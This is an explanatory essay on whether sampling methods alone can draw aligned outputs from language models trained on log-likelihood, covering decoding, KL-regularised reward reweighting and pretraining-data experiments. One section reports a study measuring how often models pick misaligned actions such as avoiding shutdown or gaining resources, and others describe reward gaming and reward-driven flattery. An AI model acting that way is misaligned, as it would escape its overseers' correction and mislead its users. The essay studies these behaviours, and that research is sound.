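# Sampling aligned outputs from language models trained on log-likelihood

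## What do the training objective and the sampling method each do?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until it predicts a very large body of human writing well. That writing includes abuse and mistakes as well as sound advice and correct proofs, and a good predictor has to predict all of it. Developers who want a helpful assistant therefore usually train the model a second time, on demonstrations or ratings of good behaviour. They can instead keep the weights from the first round of training and change only the procedure that draws text from the model's probabilities.

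Whether sampling can produce aligned outputs from a model trained on log-likelihood depends on a distinction that people tend to blur. The training objective determines the probabilities the model assigns to text, and the sampling method uses those probabilities to select the text people read.

### Tokens and the probability of a text

Models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows how byte-pair encoding, the usual scheme, builds its vocabulary, using the string abcababc as an example. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, shortens the string to dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, run on a large body of English, turns an alphabet of about a hundred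 characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and makes texts much shorter to process.

Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These are the next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole output is their product. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the output and Q for the model:

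Q(y₁ y₂ … yₙ | x) = Q(y₁ | x) × Q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, the answer has probability 0.27, the product of the three. These products shrink fast as texts get longer, and a text of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹. This doesn't count against the text, because the total probability is shared among a great many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). A distribution over that many texts is too large to list, so the model specifies it indirectly, one position at a time.

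### The log-likelihood objective

The likelihood of a body of text is the probability that the model gives to it. The log-likelihood objective calls for the weights that make the logarithm of that probability as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the long product into a sum, which, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes, computers of finite precision also handle more stably:

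maximise Σ log Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t of every training text

Each term in the log-likelihood concerns one position in one text. If the next token in the training text was "Paris" and the model gave it probability 0.5, the term is −0.69. At probability 0.9, it would be −0.11. Training adjusts the weights slightly to increase the sum of these terms over a small batch of texts, then repeats this with new batches through the corpus. The corpus for Meta's Llama 3 models held about 15 trillion tokens.

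What a model trained this way converges towards follows from a short calculation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the distribution P of the training data and the distribution Q of the model it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s) / Q(s)]

where the sum runs over all texts s. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Splitting the logarithm gives

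KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log P(s) − Σ P(s) log Q(s)

The first sum is the negative of the data's entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and does not depend on the weights. The second sum, which is subtracted, is the average log-likelihood of the data under the model. Raising the log-likelihood therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, so the weights that maximise the log-likelihood also minimise the divergence. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as an identity that the training loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data. Since the divergence is zero only when Q and P are the same, a model gets the best possible score only by matching the data distribution exactly.

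Strictly, P is the training corpus, not language in general. A model that matched the corpus exactly would be a lookup table, assigning zero probability to every sentence not in the corpus. Aboulalaâ explains that real models avoid this because the network represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one context carries over to others that were not in the training data.

The order of P and Q also matters, because the divergence is not symmetric. Training averages the loss over the data, so the loss is very large when the model gives almost no probability to a text that occurs there. Giving probability to a text that never occurs raises the loss only by taking that probability away from texts that do. Aboulalaâ describes the result as mass-covering, meaning that the fitted model keeps some probability on nearly everything in its corpus, including rare and nasty texts.

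During log-likelihood training, the model conditions at every position on the true preceding tokens from the corpus, never on its own output. Baptista and colleagues point out that likelihood training requires no samples from the model. The sampler comes after training, and no term in the objective depends on which one is used.

### From a distribution to an output

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) states that "neural language models are not inherently generative." A trained model turns a context into a list of probabilities, and another procedure has to turn that list into a token. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, call this procedure a generator and treat it as a separate object with its own settings. Generating token by token is usually called decoding.

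Aboulalaâ divides decoding into two steps, first altering the model's probabilities (or leaving them alone) and then drawing a token. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, divided into a segment for each token, where each segment's length is its token's probability. A token with probability 0.45 is chosen 45% of the time. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the probabilities for the next draw.

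The basic samplers differ in what they do to the model's next-token probabilities before drawing a token. Greedy decoding makes no random draw and always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always yields the same output, which is often repetitive. Plain sampling, called ancestral sampling in the literature, draws from the probabilities unchanged. Because the probability of a text is the product of these next-token probabilities, plain sampling gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

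Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy choice.

Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 or 0.95. Unlike top-k's fixed-size set, this set shrinks to one or two tokens when they hold nearly all the probability and grows when many continuations are plausible.

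Truncation is used to avoid the long tail of unlikely tokens. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each position, plain sampling is practically certain to pick at least one token from it over 500 tokens, and every later token is conditioned on that choice. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems in 2026 normally combine temperature with nucleus truncation. DeepSeek publishes its settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not. Several leading models now accept only their default settings.

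All these methods choose continuations using the model's own scores, without any outside judgement of whether a continuation is true, kind or useful. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that greedy choice and temperature sampling solve the same optimisation problem. Both maximise the expected model score minus a regularisation term, which for temperature sampling favours spreading the probability out. Top-k and nucleus sampling also use only the model's ranking and probabilities.

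### Base models, reward models and aligned outputs

A base model has had only the training described so far. Post-training is any later training that changes its weights. It may apply the log-likelihood objective again to a smaller set of chosen examples, or it may use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards what scores well. Baptista and colleagues write the usual reinforcement learning objective as maximising the expected reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. The β term keeps the new model from moving too far from the old one. The direction of this divergence is the reverse of that in likelihood training, because the average is now over the new model's own outputs.

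The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that rates outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Typically people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model so that the preferred answers score higher. Welleck and colleagues distinguish two stand-ins here. A reward function stands in for what the user would actually find acceptable, which nobody can usually measure, and a learned scorer stands in for the reward function.

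*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines alignment as getting AI agents to behave in accordance with human intentions. The standard for an aligned output is less demanding, since the output only has to be helpful, honest and harmless by some stated measure. *PITA* (2025), which proposes a method for steering a model with frozen weights, lists helpfulness, correctness and sentiment among the criteria a user might set, and an output can easily meet one of these and fail another.

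### Four answers to one prompt

In a toy example, a parent asks a base model how to bring down a small child's fever, and only four answers are possible. One offers no help, one recommends a dangerous dose, one gives sound advice, and one gives sound advice and also explains when to call a doctor. Each answer is a complete output, so its probability is the product of many next-token probabilities.

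| Answer | Probability under the base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, unhelpful | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, harmful | 0.30 | −1 |
| C, good | 0.15 | 1 |
| D, excellent | 0.05 | 2 |

Plain sampling gives the harmful answer 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × (−1) + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.05, slightly worse than if the model always gave the noncommittal answer, which has a reward of 0. This example assumes the rewards are correct, which real reward models can't guarantee.

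If answers to such questions appeared in the training corpus in exactly these proportions, these probabilities would maximise the log-likelihood. A second model might swap two of them, giving the harmful answer a probability of 0.05 and the excellent one 0.30. Its average reward under plain sampling would be 0.70. Its KL divergence from the data would be 0.30 × log(0.30/0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.30), or about 0.45 nats, compared with zero for the first model. The second model would therefore do worse on the training objective, even though it would give the harmful answer less often and the excellent one more often.

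If we add a filter to the faithful model that rejects answer B and samples again, the parent never receives the dangerous dose. The model still gives B a probability of 0.30, so anyone who runs the same weights without the filter will get B at that rate. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) distinguishes training-time alignment, which modifies the weights so that the model internalises the desired behaviour, from inference-time alignment, which steers generation without changing the weights. An aligned output is therefore no evidence of an aligned model. Even plain sampling from this model produces a good or excellent answer one time in five.

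For somebody who wants to help the parent, though, good outputs may be enough. The model's distribution already contains good answers, and the difficulty is sampling them more often than the model does by default. A sampler might draw several complete answers and use a reward model to select one, or it might adjust the next-token probabilities during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sorts existing methods by this distinction. Both approaches sample from a reweighted version of the base model's distribution, and the reweighting has to use something like the right-hand column of the table, which is not part of the log-likelihood objective or the basic samplers. The remaining question is whether any sampler can produce aligned outputs with the weights fixed, and what it needs besides the model.

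## Is a model trained on log-likelihood unaligned by default?

Many researchers think that training on log-likelihood doesn't produce aligned outputs by itself, and call such models unaligned by default. If it did, plain sampling would be enough. The phrase combines two claims. The first is that ordinary text contains a great deal that nobody wants from an assistant, and a model that imitates the text well will reproduce it. The second is that log-likelihood is the wrong objective to maximise, even on better text. A cleaner corpus would address the first problem but not the second.

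### What a faithful imitator copies

In the fever example, the model predicted the imagined corpus perfectly, so it gave the harmful answer a probability of 0.30 because writers gave that answer 30% of the time. Real corpora have the same problem on a larger scale. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate from internet text.

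How much of this a model produces depends on the prompt, because a model continues a document the way it began. A blog post presenting the paper, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gives two examples. Models given buggy Python code tend to write more buggy code, and models given a prompt that expresses an opinion tend to agree with it. Both are reasonable predictions of how such documents continue. Some of these problems get worse as models get better at prediction, so a stronger base model won't fix them.

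Korbak's post concludes that the log-likelihood objective is "clearly (outer) misaligned" with what people want from an assistant. "Outer" means that the mismatch is in the objective the developers wrote, regardless of what goals, if any, the trained model has. But the post bases this conclusion on undesirable content in the training data, so the conclusion would need a new argument if the data did not contain such content.

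By 2024, the view that language models are unaligned by default after pretraining was close to a consensus. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, has a part titled "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models" and reports that imitation of undesirable text was widely believed to be the chief cause. The review defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, but the failures it lists are failures of output: stereotypes, invented facts, leaked private details, and information on illegal activities. It is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, but that belief doesn't distinguish the effect of the training data from the effect of the objective.

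Filtering harmful text out of the training data works less well than one would hope. Anwar and colleagues point out that filters usually rely on hand-written rules or narrow classifiers, while the harm in a passage often depends on its context. Simple filters also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups, which makes the model worse at the language those groups use. Some of the ugliest text is historical, and removing accounts of slavery or genocide would make the model more ignorant and probably no kinder.

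Most of what people write is harmless, though, and so is most of what a model that imitates them writes. When Korbak and colleagues trained a small model in the standard way on a broad mixture of documents and drew 4,096 samples from it without a prompt, a classifier gave the samples an average toxicity probability of 1.4%. That rate still matters to a company whose model holds millions of conversations a day, and the rate rises when a user supplies prompts that invite abuse.

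### What the objective counts

The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per token, all weighted equally. A crank's sentence therefore counts as much as a physician's, and a word that determines whether the advice is right or wrong counts as much as a comma in the same text.

In a 200-token passage about treating a fever, one token might give the dose. A model that raises its probability for the correct dose from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.68 to the passage's log-likelihood. It would add 1.98, nearly three times as much, if it left that probability at 0.5 and raised the probability of each of the other 199 tokens by one per cent of its value (from 0.300 to 0.303, for example). But that improvement would make the model no safer for a parent who asks about the dose.

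At first, a model in training therefore improves its log-likelihood more by learning grammar, spelling and common phrases than by getting things right. A fluent but false paragraph can score better than a clumsy but true one. A model might also use much of its capacity to learn the names of small towns, or to reproduce typing errors at the rate people make them, before it learns much logic. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, largely fit this description, as its grammar was nearly faultless but its longer texts lost coherence.

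This objection matters less as models improve. Equal weighting affects the order in which a model learns things and what a model of limited size leaves out, but it doesn't change the optimum. A model that matched the data exactly would have the doses right wherever the data had them right, and its only errors would be those in the data.

The penalty for leaving anything out persists at the optimum. Suppose a developer takes the faithful model from the fever example and cuts the probability of the harmful answer from 0.30 to 0.01, sharing the difference among the other three answers in proportion. The KL divergence from the data rises from zero to 0.78 nats, and cutting the probability to zero would make the loss infinite. If the developer instead moves 0.29 of the probability proportionally from all four answers to a new answer that never occurs in the data, the divergence rises to only 0.34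 nats, even if the new answer is worse than the dangerous dose. So when the data contain harmful answers, dropping them raises the loss more than moving the same amount of probability to an answer outside the data.

The penalty applies within each context, which makes it less severe. If dangerous advice appears mostly on certain forums and in a certain style, a good model can learn to confine such advice to prompts that look like those forums, though it still has to assign the advice some probability there.

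### Why a calibrated model guesses

The complaints about copying apply only if the corpus contains some bad text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) gives an argument that applies even if it contains none. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that statements it rates at one in ten are true about one time in ten. Log-likelihood training pushes models towards calibration, because a model that matched its data distribution would be calibrated.

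Suppose a corpus correctly states the birthdays of many obscure people, once each. A model trained on it is then given the start of a sentence about the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. The model has no information about the date, so if it is calibrated, it gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. A sampled date will therefore be wrong about 364 times out of 365, even though every sentence in the corpus is true.

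According to the theorem, the rate of false statements about facts of this kind is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The Good–Turing estimate links the two quantities, because it uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much has not been seen at all. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to claims missing from its training data. Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are many more false ones, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

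The result applies only to arbitrary facts, meaning those that a model could not work out from patterns in other text, so it does not cover arithmetic. It also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that the corpus repeats many times. Finally, it assumes that the model makes a statement instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues address this last condition in a 2025 sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that guessing persists through later training partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

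Because of that condition, the argument also depends on the data more than it appears to. People who don't know a birthday usually write nothing about it, so the corpus contains few admissions of ignorance in the places where a model would need examples of them. If the writers had had only the information available to the model, and had admitted when they didn't know something, log-likelihood training would have taught the model to produce such admissions too.

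### Could different data be enough?

The same reply works against the whole claim about the objective. If an aligned model already existed, a developer could run it on an enormous range of prompts and train a new model on its outputs with the ordinary log-likelihood objective. A model gets the best possible score by matching its training text, so the new model would score best by producing the same aligned outputs. Developers routinely do something similar in distillation, where they train small models on the outputs of large ones, and it works well.

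Whether a model trained on log-likelihood produces aligned outputs depends partly on its data. If it learned to match the outputs of an aligned agent, its outputs would be aligned too, although its goals might still differ from the agent's.

Two counting arguments seem to support a stronger claim, that the dataset settles nearly everything about a model and the choice of training objective hardly matters, but they don't establish it. The first is that each token of training text constrains the weights a little, as an equation constrains its unknowns, and a large training run has many more tokens than weights, so enough well-chosen tokens should be able to produce almost any model, including an aligned one. The second is that picking one training objective from the plausible candidates takes perhaps a few tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions.

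Neither count proves much. Equations determine their unknowns only if they are independent, and human text is very repetitive. The bit count measures how much a choice could influence the result rather than how much it does. Reversing the sign of the objective takes one bit and would ruin any model. Someone who holds the dataset view can fairly reply that this isn't a reasonable objective, but their argument then depends partly on what counts as reasonable.

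A more serious problem is that a suitable dataset could exist without anybody being likely to assemble it. Training objectives could differ in the way that programming languages do. Any program you can write in one general-purpose language you can also write in another, but the choice still matters because each language makes some programs easy to write and others hard. To compare objectives usefully, we would need to know what share of the datasets that people could realistically collect would lead to an aligned model under each one, and nobody knows how to measure that. A defender of the dataset view can concede all of this and still bet that the simple objectives in use would give much the same model from the same text. That bet is sensible, but the distillation argument doesn't show that it's right.

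### Same text, different training signal

Korbak and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to the bet. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens, for three tasks: writing without toxic language, writing without personal information, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, Python's style guide. For each task, an automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of the training text. They compared plain log-likelihood training with five ways of using the grades.

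Filtering drops documents with low average grades. Conditional training keeps every document and puts a control token before each sentence or line to mark whether its grade passes a threshold. At sampling time, the user starts the model off with the token for good text. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly graded passages. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each passage's log-likelihood by a factor that grows exponentially with its grade. Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts a learned estimate of the grade from the actual grade.

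Conditional training did best overall. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also did well, and beat conditional training on Python style, but it greatly reduced general ability on two of the three tasks (estimated from the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3 or, for code, a related model). The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly. Conditional training roughly matched the plain model on tests of language understanding but was worse at solving programming problems.

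Timing also mattered. The team took plain models partway through training and switched them to the graded objectives for the last half or the last tenth of the tokens. On personal information, conditional training reached a score of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used for the last half, and 0.0023 when used for the last tenth. In his post, Korbak suggests that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but he admits that the evidence for this is thin.

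These models are small, and the same classifier scored both the training text and the results, so a score of 0.0011 reflects only that classifier's ratings. An automated adversary could still find prompts that drew out bad text, and its success kept rising through ten rounds with no sign of levelling off, even for the best models.

Conditional training, the winning method, uses the log-likelihood objective unchanged, as does filtering. The team changed only the training text, adding labels for conditional training and removing documents for filtering. The methods that changed the objective did worse on the whole. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that log-likelihood is the wrong thing to maximise, and for the idea that ordinary text lacks information about which parts of it people approve of. Anwar and colleagues report that Google's researchers later used control tokens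 while training PaLM 2, a much larger model, and drastically reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the documents.

Conditional training also relies partly on sampling and partly on training. The model learns the abusive text along with the rest, and a control token at the start determines which kind the sampler is likely to draw. But the token has this effect only because somebody graded the training text beforehand.

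### Same objective, different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead held the objective fixed and changed a small part of the text. They wanted to test whether the many stories and essays about dangerous AI on the internet make models behave like the AIs they describe. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, the team added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems take the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

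To test the models, the team used Claude Opus 4.5 to help write 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation to an AI system and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action would always appeal to a system with its own goals, for example by helping it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

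| Training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions | The same, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

The figures from Tice and colleagues give the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action. All the models were trained on the same objective, but in the last row, documents making up 1% of the text lowered the rate from 45% to 9%. The rate fell nearly as much on questions that the documents had never covered, and much of the gap remained after post-training.

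The baseline's 45% is hard to interpret, however, because choosing at random would give the misaligned action half the time. It could mean that ordinary text had given this model a bad character, or that the model had hardly any settled tendency at all. The filtered model's lower rate favours the first reading somewhat. In the third row, the model that had read the most about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the model that had read ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, which would fit other work on toxic text, but they don't claim to have explained the result. When they added the misaligned documents only near the end of base training, the models remained worse than the baseline after post-training.

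The last row also doesn't show that post-training needs this help. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, ordinary open models of similar size with their own post-training, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time on the same questions, with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues used a simplified post-training recipe whose safety examples mostly covered misuse rather than the power-seeking and deception in the questions.

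The improvement persisted when the team trained the finished models further on harmless material, over 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python, but it gave no protection against training on harmful material. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, regardless of their pretraining data.

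### How much morality comes with the text?

These results have encouraged a more hopeful view of base models, in which pretraining supplies a usable moral prior that later training only has to build on. Tice and colleagues define an alignment prior as the mixture of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it in a role, such as an AI assistant. There is good reason to expect this prior to contain something useful, because a model that predicts advice columns, court judgments and apologies has to represent what people think is right, at least well enough to guess the next word. Korbak's post similarly argues that the preferences in web text are diverse and inconsistent but put very little probability on catastrophic outcomes, so a model that stays close to that text should rarely produce them.

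The best evidence for this view comes from a variation on the same experiment. The team trained the ordinary base model on one billion further tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. Those documents made up less than a thousandth of all the model's training data, yet its rate of misaligned choices fell to 0.9%. The model probably knew the difference between honesty and deception already, and learned from the documents which of the two to expect from an AI system. It is hard to believe that it learned the difference itself from so little text.

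In the same experiment, the same quantity of documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 73.5%. A small amount of text could therefore shift the same base model in either direction, which suggests that the prior does little to determine whether the model ends up aligned. Ordinary text had given the model the knowledge it needed for aligned behaviour, but at most a weak inclination to act on it. That knowledge is very useful for sampling aligned answers from a base model without retraining it, because the sampler can only find answers that the model is already able to produce.

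"Unaligned by default" therefore fairly describes how developers normally train base models, but not log-likelihood itself. On ordinary text, the objective rewards a model for reproducing good and bad answers in the proportions in which people wrote them, and no term in it separates the two. The model is not trained to prefer good answers, though its outputs can still be harmless most of the time. Maximising likelihood does not always lead to unaligned outputs. In both experiments, the largest improvements came from models that maximised likelihood after someone had labelled or chosen some of the text based on what people want.

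## What distribution should an aligned sampler draw from?

In the fever example, the base model gives the two good answers a combined probability of only 0.20. A sampler that always returned the highest-reward answer would fix that, but it would depend entirely on the reward being right. Much of the work on aligned sampling instead targets the base model's distribution, shifted towards high-reward outputs by a controlled amount.

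### Reweighting the base model

Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives to output y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The target distribution is

Q\*(y | x) = Q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The exponential turns a reward, which can be negative, into a positive multiplier. The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of Q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible output. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The positive number β sets how strongly the reward counts. With β = 1, the four answers come out as follows.

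| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unhelpful | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.36 |
| B, harmful | 0.30 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.110 | 0.08 |
| C, good | 0.15 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.408 | 0.29 |
| D, excellent | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.27 |

The products add up to about 1.39, which is Z. The average reward rises from −0.05 to about 0.75.

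Adding the same amount to every reward changes Z but not the target, so only differences in reward matter. For example, the base model makes B six times as likely as D, but D's reward is three points higher. This difference multiplies D's odds against B by e³, or about 20, so D is more than three times as likely as B under the target.

A large β keeps the target near the base model, and a small one pushes it towards the single best answer:

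| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

β is a price, in units of reward per nat of divergence, so its size means nothing apart from the scale of the rewards. Multiply every reward by ten and β by ten, and the target stays the same. Developers who can't say what β should be can choose a divergence instead. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to train language models on human feedback did this with an automatic controller, which raised β by up to 2% per update when the model had moved further than intended and lowered it when the model had moved less.

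### The same distribution from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is post-training against a reward model fitted to people's judgements, and it looks like a different project. For any candidate distribution M, and leaving out the prompt to save space, its objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

J(M) = Σ M(y) r(y) − β Σ M(y) log [M(y) / Q(y)]

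To find the M that makes J largest, take the logarithm of the definition of Q\* and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [Q\*(y) / Q(y)] + β log Z

Now substitute this for r(y) in the first sum. Since the probabilities M(y) add up to one, the constant β log Z comes through unchanged:

J(M) = β log Z + β Σ M(y) log [Q\*(y) / Q(y)] − β Σ M(y) log [M(y) / Q(y)]

The terms in log Q(y) cancel, and what remains is

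J(M) = β log Z − β KL(M‖Q\*)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on M. J is therefore largest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when M equals Q\*. The maximum value of J is β log Z.

The fever example illustrates this. With β = 1, log Z is 0.33, which equals the target's average reward of 0.75 minus its divergence of 0.42. The unchanged base model scores −0.05. A model that always gave the excellent answer would get a reward of 2, but its divergence from the base model would be 3.00 nats, so it would score −1.00, lower than the base model.

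*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof along these lines and notes that the result was already known. The same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a hard-to-compute distribution by adjusting one that is easier to handle.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the KL penalty, reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Researchers have seen it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where it makes the text repetitive and less fluent. One model, rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris", learned to mention Paris as often as possible, although a single mention earned the full reward.

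Better exploration would not prevent collapse, because the collapsed distribution maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues therefore credit the penalty for RLHF's success. They add that Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model towards a similar target without reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

### Reward as evidence

The title of their paper refers to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales. The formula for Q\* has the same form. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the target is the posterior, the updated distribution.

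We can interpret a reward as evidence by imagining a judge who approves each answer with some probability. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the fever example leaves the target distribution unchanged, and the exponentials become 0.14 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.37 for C and 1 for D. These all lie between zero and one, so they can serve as the judge's approval probabilities. If we repeatedly sample answers from the base model, the judge approves about 19% of them, and the approved answers follow the target distribution exactly. The target is therefore the base model's distribution conditional on approval. Halving β is equivalent to requiring the judge to approve the same answer twice.

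No such judge exists, so the developer decides how much weight to give the evidence by choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to use predictive models safely, interprets the penalty in the same way. As the penalty weakens, the update goes from modest to nearly treating the reward as certain.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing such settings. It also does not yet explain, they concede, why the average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence as training goes on. In the fever example, the gain in reward is similarly about 1.2 times the square root of the divergence in each row of the table for different values of β. But each row is a finished optimum for its own β, while the experiments followed single training runs, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

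### Choosing the target and reaching it

The more practical benefit of the Bayesian reading is that it separates what Korbak and colleagues call modelling (writing down the desired distribution) from inference (sampling from that distribution or one close to it).

Exponential reweighting is the usual option, but it never reduces a probability to zero. At β = 1, the parent still gets the dangerous dose 8% of the time, even though the sampler matches its target distribution exactly. Where some outputs are never acceptable, a developer can instead use a yes-or-no rule that gives forbidden outputs zero probability and rescales the rest. The paper's example is a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before.

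Applying the rule to answer B gives A, C and D probabilities of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, with an average reward of 0.36 and a divergence of 0.36 nats. Exponential reweighting with the same divergence would reach an average reward of about 0.68, the maximum for any distribution that close to the base model, but it would still give B, the dangerous dose, a probability of 9%. A developer can also forbid B first and then reweight the other answers at β = 1, which gives an average reward of about 0.90 and no dangerous answers. Another option is to reduce the reward's influence wherever the reward model's score is uncertain.

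Inference can be done by training or by sampling. RLHF trains the model, searching for weights whose distribution is as close as possible to the target, though in general no weights match it exactly. Sampling leaves the weights unchanged, and its simplest case is the earlier filter that rejected answer B and sampled again. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria, 2025) builds a sampler for the same exponential target. It argues that a trained model learns one approximation for all prompts, so it may do well on typical prompts but stray from the target on a particular one. A sampler can use its computation on the prompt at hand.

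Separating the choice of target (modelling) from the sampling algorithm (inference) makes failures easier to diagnose. If a sampler reaches its target and the outputs are still bad, the target is at fault and a better algorithm won't help, whereas bad outputs despite a sound target mean the algorithm needs work. A slow but accurate sampler could therefore show whether a target is worth having before anyone pays to train a model towards it. In a reply to readers of the paper's online version, Korbak judged modelling to be more neglected than inference, since people rarely treat the target as something they can write down and analyse. He thought inference was a generic problem that would attract researchers anyway.

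### What the equivalence leaves open

The derivation implies that a sampler that drew exactly from Q\* would produce every output with the same probability as a model that RLHF had trained to the optimum, given the same base model, reward and β. Sampling can therefore match RLHF in principle without changing the base model's weights.

Z is easy to compute for four answers, but there are some 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. No computer can add up a sum that long, and Faria calls exact sampling from the target intractable. Dividing the target probability of one finished output by that of another cancels Z, so a sampler can compare two candidates without computing Z. Many practical methods use this to get partly around the problem.

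The proof also does not show that the reward is right. It holds for any reward function, including one that gives flattery high scores, and the target then shifts towards flattery just as efficiently.

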